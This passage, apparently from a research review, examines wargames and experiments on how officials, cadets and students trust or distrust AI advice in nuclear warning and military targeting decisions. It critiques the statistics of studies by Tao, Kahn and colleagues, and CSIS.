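The difference matters to a leader because, if both systems detect attacks equally well, a warning from the one with fewer false alarms provides five times as much evidence of an attack. A month without an attack provides no evidence about whether the AI would have missed one.

It is also hard to keep testing a system without using it when its results are alarming. If the experimental system indicated an attack and the official one did not, someone would have to decide whether to tell the president, who could not easily ignore the warning. If officials decided in advance to withhold such warnings, they would give up whatever protection the system might offer, at least until the crisis was over. It is unclear from the published account whether the players discussed who would see the output.

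Participants in the wider project suggested more general safeguards. They wanted AI in nuclear command to give leaders more time to check for false alarms and deliberate deception before making an irreversible decision. They also called for more AI red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

### How strong is the evidence that players distrusted AI?

Wehsener and colleagues did not publish a measurement of the gap between trust in people and trust in machines, but they say its size deserves further study. Measuring it would take an experiment in which the same report, with the same record of accuracy, came from a human analyst for some players and from an AI for others. The sources that players discussed in BOUNDAR(ies) differed in many ways besides being human or AI.

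It is unclear whether the players showed algorithm aversion, because some discounting was reasonable when the systems were unfamiliar and players felt they lacked comprehensive accuracy figures. Several players argued that leaders have learned how much to doubt human intelligence but not how much to doubt an algorithm.

Others replied that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. If so, players may have trusted AI less than people partly because they trusted people too much, and raising trust in AI to match would leave leaders overconfident in both. Players also worried about automation bias, although they showed the opposite tendency. They apparently expected other decision-makers to be more easily persuaded by AI than they were.

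The AI researchers who took part had a large effect on the discussion. Wehsener and colleagues write that the researchers knew which questions to ask, and that a room of decision-makers with little technical knowledge would probably have produced very different results. They don't say how the results would have differed. Without the researchers, officials might have accepted the AI's output because nobody asked about its testing, or rejected it because nobody could explain it. Many of the researchers in the project also worked on AI safety, so they were used to looking for ways that AI can fail, and a president would have no such group to consult during a missile warning.

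The purpose of the exercise also encouraged players to doubt AI. The organisers wanted to make the risks of AI in nuclear command vivid, and included situations in which they expected AI to cause instability. They also hoped to start a discussion of confidence-building measures, steps that rivals take to reduce mistrust, such as hotlines and shared testing standards. They report that players kept raising ways to build confidence in AI, "as we had hoped". The scenario gave players many reasons to be doubtful, though this doesn't mean their doubts were insincere.

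One of the resulting proposals is to have people brief leaders on some AI outputs. A good briefer could add context, such as pointing out that the radar has detected nothing. But if leaders do trust people more than machines, they might also believe an AI's mistake more readily when they hear it from an officer. The briefer would have to make clear which parts came from the AI and which had independent support.

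Even specialists in this kind of research treat such exercises as exploratory. Andrew Reddie, who co-wrote the BOUNDAR(ies) study, also co-wrote *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues). It says that wargames have often been one-offs, built mainly for exploration, and may not collect data rigorously. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, recommends simpler games that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, with and without AI advice. He says that a tabletop exercise he doesn't name, run by the institute, produced useful insights but was not an experiment of this kind.

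In the 2015 experiment, planners answered 13 questions about their trust in the modelling software. The scores clustered around the middle of the scale, and military and civilian planners trusted the software equally. A similar questionnaire in BOUNDAR(ies) could have shown whether engineers and officials distrusted the AI to the same degree and whether their trust changed between rounds, but not whether their distrust was justified.

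Wehsener and colleagues also leave open whether the gap was due to unfamiliarity, and whether more training or easier access to experts would help policymakers. Horowitz and Kahn's survey experiment on identifying aircraft, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, suggests that better evidence about a system might not reassure everyone. People with above-average trust in AI were substantially more likely to change their answers when they learned that the AI had undergone extensive testing and training, but this information mattered less to people with little trust in AI. The survey covered members of the public, so officials who spend their careers weighing intelligence might respond differently. If they respond the same way, the test results that players demanded would mainly persuade those who already trusted AI.

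The distrust may also fade with experience. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a "trust gap" in which people refuse to trust a machine with human work even though it performs better on tests. For example, controllers on the ground preferred aircraft with a pilot on board because they thought the pilot had more "skin in the game", although no evidence showed that this improved performance. The paper also describes research in which people were slow to trust a machine's information but, once convinced that it worked, became more willing to give up their own judgment, even when evidence suggested the machine might be wrong.

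## When do people follow a machine warning against the evidence?

Players in BOUNDAR(ies) said they distrusted AI, but that doesn't show what they would do if a machine reported an attack and the other evidence showed no sign of one. Stanislav Petrov faced that situation in 1983 and didn't believe the machine. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, argues that another officer might well have trusted it, and that officers today may be less willing to question a computer.

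*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, tested this on 113 people. Nearly a third of the participants whose AI had been reliable launched nuclear weapons on its false warning, compared with fewer than one in ten of those without an AI. But in larger experiments on conventional targeting, military cadets followed bad AI advice less often than civilians did, and Israeli military personnel trusted AI less than they trusted human officers.

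### A false alarm after four good forecasts

Participants faced five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one, Tao gave them 25 early-warning indicators. An indicator might show nothing abnormal or a sudden near-silence in communications, which could mean North Korea had switched to secure channels before an attack. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike.

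The first four crises served as training. After each decision, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. Some also received a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military and nuclear material, although Tao had manipulated the output. The AI was roughly right in all four crises for one group, while for another it failed once, reporting an absurdly high risk in a low-risk crisis.

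In the fifth round the indicators looked fairly calm, but in both groups that had an AI, it reported a 67 per cent chance of attack and recommended striking first.

| Group | Launched in the fifth round | Probable count |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had been right in all four training rounds | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once in training | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

Probable counts, worked out from the percentages and the total of 113 participants, give a difference of about 23 percentage points between the reliable AI and no AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 5 to 41, so the effect could be modest or very large. If two of the 11 people who launched had held back, the interval would have included zero.

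Participants with the reliable AI also gave higher estimates of the chance of attack, so they seem to have both believed and followed the warning.

The estimates also help to explain the launches. Across all the scenarios, people tended to strike once they put the chance of attack at about 61 per cent. Under the rule for weighing the two possible mistakes, that threshold makes sense for someone who thinks a needless nuclear strike is only about 1.6 times as bad as failing to strike before a real attack. The AI's figure of 67 per cent was just above the threshold, so anyone who adopted it had reason to launch by that standard. A false warning of 50 per cent might have led to far fewer launches. Even at 67 per cent, about two-thirds of the group did not launch.

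The people who launched probably relied on the AI too much. Four good forecasts are little evidence of reliability, since an adviser who is right only three times in four would still get four in a row right about 32 per cent of the time. The AI's assessment also drew entirely on the 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so it gave them no new evidence. They might reasonably have thought that it interpreted the indicators better than they did, but that is a weak basis for starting a nuclear war.

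It is less clear that they deferred to the AI because it was a machine. Tao had no comparison group with a human adviser and acknowledges that a credible human assessment might have been just as persuasive. The AI also gave its estimate at the same time as its advice to strike, so nobody can tell which had more effect.

The participants were 27 on average, and about 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise. Seven per cent knew about nuclear security and 9 per cent had a military affiliation. All the launch rates come from one scenario, which may have been unusually persuasive or easy to doubt.

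### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians of similar age and education. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from the nine-country survey that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022, and the cadets did the same task in 2025.

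Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten aircraft in partly hidden images. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right. They also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

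The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI.

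Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that both groups were more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice.

This conclusion is doubtful because of how Kahn and colleagues seem to have counted. They treat a person as following advice only if that person switched to it. Their total for the cadets is 516 rounds, and the design would produce about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × a 4 in 9 chance of getting the AI). The total therefore seems to cover nearly all such rounds, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then heard the AI agree would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers because they were confident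 in them.

The result for wrong advice is more reliable, but it doesn't prove that West Point teaches people to handle AI well. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. They also knew more about AI, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI advanced. The academy may also attract people who are harder to sway. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians, whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

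Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing testing. Whether the source was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Giving more weight to tested sources was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but the description was misleading. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" sources were no more accurate than the others.

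### Israeli personnel approving strikes

The largest experiment on military personnel found aversion to AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of a military AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

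*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

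The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan for a survey with simulated decisions. Real targeting may be different. Early press reports said that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to decide on targets from an AI system called Lavender, which would leave little time to question its output. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were likely incorrect, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

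People may also disregard an AI without distrusting it. Researchers for the Australian Army Research Centre observed participants in realistic simulations of ethical decisions on the battlefield. Their findings suggest that people sometimes don't consider the AI's data at all.

### How both results can be true

Tao compared people advised by an AI with people who had no adviser, while the Israeli researchers compared AI advice with human advice. These comparisons could give opposite results even for the same people.

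People can trust a machine more than it deserves and still trust it less than they trust a person. Suppose 9 per cent of a group would launch with no advice, 31 per cent after a warning from an AI, and 45 per cent after the same warning from a trusted officer. The first two figures are close to Tao's, and the third is invented. Comparing the AI's warning with no advice, as Tao did, would show automation bias, because the warning more than tripled the launch rate. The Israeli comparison, between the AI and the officer, would show algorithm aversion in the same group, because fewer people followed the AI.

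People can prefer human advice and still show automation bias. If 70 per cent of participants approved an unjustified strike on an officer's advice and 50 per cent approved it on an AI's, they would be following both sources too readily. Researchers can detect this only by including recommendations they know to be wrong, as Kahn and colleagues did.

People may also refuse to rely on an AI they think is accurate. A soldier might believe the AI's identification of a target but think a person should take responsibility for intelligence that could get civilians killed. An approval rate doesn't show whether people object for this reason or because they doubt the AI's accuracy.

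### What makes people more or less willing to follow

A system's past performance has the clearest effect in a nuclear scenario. Tao's two AI groups saw the same final warning, but the launch rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the group that had seen the AI fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

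Tao suggests that months or years of good results could create deeper trust than four rounds did. Nobody has tested this in a nuclear scenario, but the concern is serious because a warning system can earn such trust by correctly reporting no attack for years, and that record is little evidence that its alarms would be true.

The effect of expertise is harder to isolate because researchers can't assign people to be experts. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* estimates that, in the nine-country survey, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and experience and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But switching can correct a mistake as well as cause one, so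 these rates alone don't show who relied on the AI too much.

People who got every practice round right later switched their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. If confidence from practice helps people resist bad advice, nuclear decision-makers are at a disadvantage, because they get no feedback on real attacks. They might therefore rely on a machine, or trust their own judgment without good grounds. None of these experiments tested national leaders.

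Higher stakes increased aversion in the Israeli study, yet Tao's participants followed an AI in launching a nuclear strike. This may be because refusing a conventional strike is the cautious choice when many civilians are at risk. In a missile warning, both choices can seem reckless, because refusing to act may leave one's own country open to attack. This is conjecture, since neither study varied the danger of doing nothing. The stakes were also imaginary in both, and what people choose in a survey may have little to do with what they would do as president.

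More information closed the gap between AI and human advice in the Israeli study, but equal trust is only desirable if the two sources are equally good. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, which would be a better result than higher approval. Kahn and colleagues cite other research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people with little knowledge of AI. Tao's participants had all the underlying evidence, yet about 11 of the 35 with the reliable AI still launched. An explanation may help only if people have the time and skill to compare it with the evidence.

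Researchers know least about whether people treat a machine's advice to act differently from its advice to hold back. The AI recommended a strike in both Tao's experiment and the Israeli one, so the direction of the advice can't by itself explain why the results differed. Kahn and colleagues randomly varied whether the advice identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, but their main results combine the two cases.

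In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. In a nuclear crisis, an AI might similarly report that an apparent attack was a false alarm while frightened officers were convinced that it was real. An exercise that includes only false warnings of attack can't show whether officers would listen to the AI in that situation.

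Organisations can also make people defer to a machine regardless of what they think of it. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn write that established practice favoured the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the result can be bad even if the soldiers are unbiased. Surveys of individuals miss this because participants have no orders to follow and no superior to answer to.

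### Training people with deliberate failures

Tao's result suggests that letting operators see the AI fail during training could make them less likely to follow its warnings against the evidence. After one failure, the launch rate was almost the same as without an AI. Tao recommends training that demonstrates different kinds of failure, but calls the evidence tentative.

The two launch rates differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval was about 13 points in either direction, so they may be less similar than they look. The AI also made the same kind of error in training as in the test, giving an alarmingly high estimate when the indicators looked calm. Participants may have learned only that this AI exaggerates. They might still have believed a false warning that came with ambiguous indicators, or trusted an AI that missed a real attack. They took the test minutes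 after the training, so Tao's result doesn't show whether the effect would last through months of quiet duty.

The more serious danger is that trained operators will ignore a true warning. The warning in Tao's final round was false, so participants would have held their fire whether they weighed the AI's output carefully or had stopped listening to it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* cites earlier research in which people trusted a system less after it failed, even if it was normally highly reliable. Training could therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion and still appear successful when tested with a false warning.

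Whether that would be a good trade depends on what the warning is for. Of 100 warnings that each have a 9 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier example of a single alarm, about 91 are false and nine are real. Suppose training cuts the share of false warnings that people act on from 31 to 9 per cent, as in Tao's experiment, but also cuts the share of real warnings they act on from 90 to 60 per cent (invented figures). Training would then prevent about 20 mistaken responses but cause people to miss about three more real attacks.

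The training is clearly worthwhile for a president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, if a mistaken launch is at least as bad as failing to launch in a real attack. But it could leave a bomber commander less prepared, because a mistaken bomber alert like the one in the earlier example does little harm, and preventing 20 of them matters far less than missing three attacks.

Better training would include true warnings as well as false ones. In some exercises the AI would correctly predict an attack despite calm indicators, and in others it would miss an attack. Instructors could then measure how often trainees followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. If both rates fell by the same amount, the trainees would have learned to distrust the AI without learning to recognise its mistakes.

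Deciding how often the AI should fail in training is also difficult. An AI that fails in one round out of four, as Tao's did, may teach too much distrust if the real system fails once in a hundred uses. But if the training AI also failed once in a hundred rounds, about 82 per cent of trainees would see no failures in 20 rounds. Instructors probably have to show more failures than the real system would produce, and tell trainees that they are doing so. Nobody has tested whether people can remember a vivid failure and still apply the true failure rate.

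Governments have mostly focused on automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to help personnel understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm and may need different training. Their data can't show what that training should be, because they compared two existing groups without training either one.

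## What do players do when a rival's AI is unknown to them?

In crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran in early 2023, national security professionals hit back harder with conventional weapons when they didn't know how a rival used AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which covers two tabletop exercises with 29 players in all, reports no other statistically significant difference between players who knew about the rival's AI and players who didn't.

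The players read about this AI in an intelligence estimate but never saw any of its output. They had to guess how the software, and the leaders who relied on it, would interpret Green State's moves.

### Three rounds against a scripted rival

The players represented Green State, a nuclear power with a treaty commitment to a smaller ally, Orange State. Purple State, also a nuclear power, had a maritime dispute with Orange. Green and Purple each had a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. CSIS adapted the game from Corcyra, an earlier exercise on competition and cyber escalation. It invented the countries so that players would bring fewer of their beliefs about the United States and China into the game.

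All 29 players had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups, which met in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives, which were to deter Purple from attacking Orange and to limit the risk of a wider war. Only the intelligence estimate differed. One group learned how much AI Purple had, and that the two sides were evenly matched. The other group knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it to make decisions.

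This was a 1.5-sided game, with a script in which Purple escalated in every round whatever the players did.

In the first round, each player chose three of 24 options for deterring Purple during a standoff over Orange. The options were diplomatic, informational, military or economic, and each category had six, ranging from level 1 (the mildest) to level 6.

Purple then fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Orange intercepted half of them, but the others killed as many as 20 of its personnel and four Green military advisers. Jamming and cyber intrusions hit both countries at the same time. Purple called the attack limited and threatened broader ones if either country responded. Each player recommended a military response and chose which part of Purple's battle network it should affect. CSIS divided the network, which links a military's sensors to its weapons,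 into five layers: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making and "effectors", mainly the weapons themselves.

In the third round, Purple damaged Green's ability to see a nuclear attack coming. Its conventional strikes hit major early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, as well as bomber airfields and ports that supported Green's submarines. Green lost 10 per cent of its air and naval forces. Orange lost more than 30 per cent of its combat power, and its leaders survived an attempt to kill them. Purple threatened to expand its attacks, possibly with nuclear weapons, if Green struck again, but the players chose another military response.

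They also rated the nuclear risk of their military responses on a six-point scale:

1. No risk
2. Limited conventional fighting
3. Conventional strikes on nuclear forces and their supporting systems
4. A limited nuclear attack
5. A large nuclear attack on those forces and systems
6. A large nuclear attack on civilians

### More probing, then a harder blow

| Measure | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
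|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of options, round 1 | Several kinds combined | Several kinds combined | No |
| Level of pressure, round 1 | 10 choices at level 1, 14 at level 3 | 4 choices at level 1, 23 at level 3 | No |
| Layer targeted | Mostly processing and decision-making | Mostly weapons | No |
| Perceived nuclear risk, round 2 | Limited conventional retaliation | Limited conventional retaliation | No |
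| Perceived nuclear risk, round 3 | Higher: conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Higher: conventional strikes on nuclear forces | No |
| Conventional response, round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger, more decisive strikes | Yes |

Every player in both groups used more than one kind of option in the first round. CSIS concludes that the rival's AI did not change the players' basic strategy, which was to combine diplomacy, intelligence and other pressure while looking for a way out of the crisis.

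Players chose Level 3 options 60 per cent of the time when the rival's AI was unknown and 36 per cent of the time when it was known. CSIS interprets these mid-level choices as attempts to test Purple's abilities and resolve. Players who knew about the AI chose the mildest signals more often because they expected Purple's network to notice such signals.

Uncertainty seems to have concentrated first responses in the middle of the scale rather than making them more forceful overall. If the average level was about the same in both groups, as CSIS reports, the players who knew about the AI must have balanced their milder choices with more forceful ones.

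The counts also don't quite match the number of players. If 14 choices were 36 per cent of one group's total and 23 were 60 per cent of the other's, each group made 38 or 39 choices, but three choices from each of 14 or 15 players would make 42 or 45. Some players may have skipped choices or missed the round. If we accept the counts and treat every choice as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 46 percentage points. But the same players made several choices each, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Level 3 is also only one of six levels at which a gap could have appeared.

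By the third round, all players considered Green and Purple to be at war. Those who knew about the AI chose limited strikes and talked about signalling to both Purple's leaders and their algorithms that a way out remained. Those who didn't know argued for "escalating to de-escalate", which meant striking hard enough to persuade Purple to stop. They still stayed below the nuclear threshold, and CSIS explains their stronger response as an attempt to make up for what they didn't know.

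Schneider and colleagues set out competing predictions in their larger wargame on cyberattacks and nuclear command. Uncertainty about a technology might push states to strike first and escalate, or it might make them hold back. The third CSIS round fits the first prediction, but only for conventional weapons, and it doesn't rule out the second for nuclear weapons.

### Surveillance that a machine might misread

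Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other intelligence equipment to the region but worried about how Purple would interpret the move. Players who knew about the AI feared that Purple's automated warning system might not be able to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They expected direct communication between leaders to reduce this danger. They also thought most such software would estimate the chance of escalation rather than simply conclude that war was imminent.

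CSIS adds that wars are rare and surveillance deployments are common, so a system that learns from past data should be slow to predict war. This is reasonable, but it depends on which data the system learned from. Suppose a country increases surveillance before 90 per cent of attacks and also in 30 per cent of crises that end peacefully (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing extra surveillance raises the estimated chance of attack from 1 per cent to only about 3 per cent. Now suppose the developers used data from calm years, when surveillance increased in only 1 per cent of peaceful periods. The software would apply a ratio of 90 and report a chance of about 48 per cent, because its data left out the crises that ended peacefully.

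In his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, *Addressing the National Security Implications of AI*, Benjamin Jensen, the lead researcher on the CSIS exercises, described crises as outliers that are hard to analyze statistically. He expected that each side would constantly need to recalibrate its models as the other changed its tactics.

Players who didn't know about Purple's AI had another reason for surveillance. They wanted to find out whether Purple was using AI to interpret its own intelligence, in case it misread Green's intentions. Some objected that the search could undermine their efforts to calm the crisis. If Purple noticed the extra aircraft and sensors, it might send forces of its own to avoid looking unprepared. The group decided that the information was worth the risk and combined surveillance with proposals for outside mediation and for moving ships and aircraft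 away from Purple.

The clearest way that ignorance about a rival's AI could cause escalation is through increased surveillance. A government watches more closely because it doesn't understand the software, which then has more activity to misinterpret. CSIS raises a similar concern about testing a rival's capabilities during a crisis. The government might not learn what it wants to know from the surveillance because, as in BOUNDAR(ies), a rival can't see from outside whether a program's output reaches the leader.

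The game couldn't show whether the surveillance would have provoked Purple, however, because the script made Purple escalate anyway.

### Which parts of the rival's network to strike

Players who knew about the AI considered attacking Purple's decision layer to slow the crisis. They thought this would give people time to respond and make it harder for Purple to retaliate at machine speed. They also discussed deceiving the AI tools that helped Purple's senior leaders analyse the crisis, hoping to gain an advantage without widening the war.

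It is doubtful that an attack on the decision layer would slow anything down. Leaders who lose their analysis software might wait for better information, or they might act before they lose anything else. Deception could also make Purple's leaders distrust accurate results, the danger that Wehsener and colleagues saw in data poisoning. Jensen gave the Senate the example of an adversary who causes American models to misidentify a school bus as a mobile missile launcher. If Green did this to Purple's models, Purple's leaders might dismiss a correct report that Green was holding back.

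The evidence on the processing layer is contradictory. According to CSIS, players who knew about the AI preferred to target both processing and decision-making, but in discussion they wanted to limit attacks on processing. Data centres often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment, and the players feared that attacking them would kill civilians and draw Purple further into the war. Individual players may have chosen the processing layer despite the group's reservations.

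Players who didn't know about the AI raised a different worry about the communication layer. If they cut Purple's links, its models would stop receiving new data and might give worse advice. A model that last received data while Green's ships were advancing could keep recommending a counterattack after the ships had turned back. CSIS also warns that blinding a rival too thoroughly could trigger an automated launch system like the Soviet "dead hand".

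The group without information about the AI mostly preferred to strike Purple's weapons. These players couldn't judge what an attack on Purple's decision-making would do, but they knew that a destroyed launcher couldn't fire back. They considered cyberattacks but chose physical strikes, which would be quick and visible and could be limited to a few proportionate targets. Their reasoning makes military sense, but destroying weapons to prevent retaliation can look like the start of a larger attack, especially if some of the launchers can also carry nuclear weapons.

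### What 29 players can show

CSIS found few significant differences, but the groups were too small to show that the differences were small. If the players divided as evenly as possible, one group had 14 people and the other 15. The uncertainty in the difference between two group averages, known as its standard error, is then

√(1/14 + 1/15) ≈ 0.37 standard deviations

A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect with a 5 per cent significance test. For groups of this size, the true difference has to be about 2.9 standard errors, or 1.08 standard deviations, to give them that chance.

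Suppose the nuclear risk ratings had a standard deviation of one point. If uncertainty about the AI led half the players to rate the risk one step higher, such as from a conventional strike on nuclear forces to a limited nuclear attack, the averages would differ by half a point. Most people would consider that an important change, but the study would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. Detecting it reliably would take about 64 players in each group.

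Even if the averages had been identical, the 95 per cent confidence interval would have extended about three-quarters of a point in each direction, so a real effect of up to that size would still have been plausible.

These calculations are generous because they assume that each player answered independently, but the players talked in their rooms and could influence one another. If each exercise had two rooms of about seven people, and answers within a room were modestly correlated (0.2), the 29 players would provide about as much information as 13 independent ones.

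The risk scale could also hide differences in how likely players think escalation is, because it records the kind of escalation they have in mind but gives little indication of its perceived probability. One player might choose "limited nuclear attack" because it seems probable, while another chooses it because even a 2 per cent chance is too serious to ignore. Uncertainty about the AI could therefore double the perceived chance of nuclear war without changing anyone's answer.

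The significant third-round result has the opposite problem. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. If uncertainty had no effect on anything and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent

A strict correction for six tests would lower the threshold for significance from 5 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. CSIS does not mention such a correction when discussing the result.

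Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. An observed difference in averages between groups of 14 and 15 has to be at least 0.76 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, any significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least 50%.

The players' reasoning adds some support because it plausibly explains why people who couldn't predict Purple's decisions targeted its weapons. But the players who argued for a harder strike were in the same rooms as those who voted for it, so the discussion and the result aren't independent evidence. The finding that uncertainty leads to stronger conventional strikes is a good hypothesis for a larger study to test.

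CSIS acknowledges that it had few observations and that age, gender or type of experience might have affected the results. Random assignment makes the groups less likely to differ in these traits, but it can't prevent such differences in so small a study. For example, if ten of the 29 players had been military officers, chance would have put at least seven in the same group about one time in four. If officers favour harder strikes, that imbalance could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

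### Is AI inherently escalatory?

CSIS set out to test the common claim that AI will make crises between nuclear powers more dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) lists several ways this might happen, including miscalculation by machines, accidents and fighting too fast for people to interrupt. Zatsepina (2026) argues that AI's speed, opacity and biases disrupt the cautious reasoning that deterrence theory expects from leaders who fear mutual destruction.

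CSIS objects that such claims rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames not designed as tests. It also argues that they neglect the benefits of information. In its view, rivals find restraint harder when they know little about each other's strength and resolve, so software that reduces this uncertainty should support deterrence. The third round fits part of this argument because the better-informed players showed more restraint, although their information was about AI rather than produced by it.

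CSIS also used the exercises to look for a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave its rival feeling less safe. It expected an AI-driven security dilemma to produce harsher first-round choices, but both groups looked for ways to escape it through diplomacy and better intelligence. CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own" and that the danger probably comes from how people interact with algorithms.

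The experiment can't support the broad conclusion that AI is not inherently escalatory. CSIS reasons that if it were, the two groups should have behaved differently. But both groups faced a rival with AI, so they would also have looked alike if the AI had made everyone more aggressive by the same amount. A fair test needs a third group whose rival has no AI, which CSIS proposes for future research.

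Even the narrower comparison is flawed, because the players who knew about Purple's AI also knew that it was about as good as their own. The others might have struck harder because they feared that Purple was ahead, and a reliable estimate showing that it was ahead could have had the same effect. To separate ignorance from fear of a stronger rival, researchers would need to tell some players that Purple's AI was better than Green's and others that it was worse.

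The game also left out most of the mechanisms that worry the people CSIS was answering. Purple's software never misread a signal or launched anything, and Green's players had instructions to avoid a wider war. Players assumed that human leaders would stay in charge on both sides. The calm first round may be a fair guide to a real crisis if those conditions hold. Jensen was less reassuring before the Senate. He asked the committee to imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis with AI on all sides, and described a tendency to speed up decisions when slowing down would be wiser. He warned that confusion could unleash "escalation and chaos".

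CSIS would also like to include more players from outside the United States, as well as the general public, because experts can fail to see change coming. The game may reflect American thinking. It offered players one set of options for deterring an attack and another for responding after Purple had used force. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites work by the scholar Dima Adamsky showing that this sharp division is a Western habit, while Russia sees deterrence as continuing during a conflict. Russian players might have seen a limited strike in the second round as another way to deter.

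The rivals' secure nuclear forces may have mattered even more. Horowitz expects states to be more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are less confident in their second-strike capability. Green and Purple both started the game able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so Green's players could lose radars and satellites and still choose a conventional response. Nobody in the CSIS exercises played a country that feared losing most of its nuclear weapons in the first attack.

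## How do short deadlines change the decision?

In a virtual-reality simulation of a Russian missile attack, most people playing the US president ordered a nuclear strike before a 15-minute clock ran out. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist who designed the simulation with Moritz Kütt, said players wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide without that information. This doesn't prove that the deadline made them launch, and no published nuclear exercise seems to have tested this by giving some players a short deadline and others a longer one.

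### Where 30 minutes go

By common estimates, a missile from a silo in Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes.

The president gets only part of that time. The real schedule is partly secret and would vary by attack, so the table below is a rough reconstruction for launch under attack. It uses the 30-minute flight time and the 15 minutes the president has in the simulation, and the other times are assumptions.

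| Minutes after launch | What happens | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors | Physics |
| 1–10 | Officers assess the sensor data, hold conferences and reach the president | People and software |
| 10–25 | The president hears the briefing and decides | The president and advisers |
| 25–30 | Crews receive and check the order, and missiles leave their silos | Procedures and machinery |
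| 30 | Warheads arrive | Physics |

The president's time is what remains of the flight after the other steps:

time to decide = flight time − time to detect and assess − time to carry out the order

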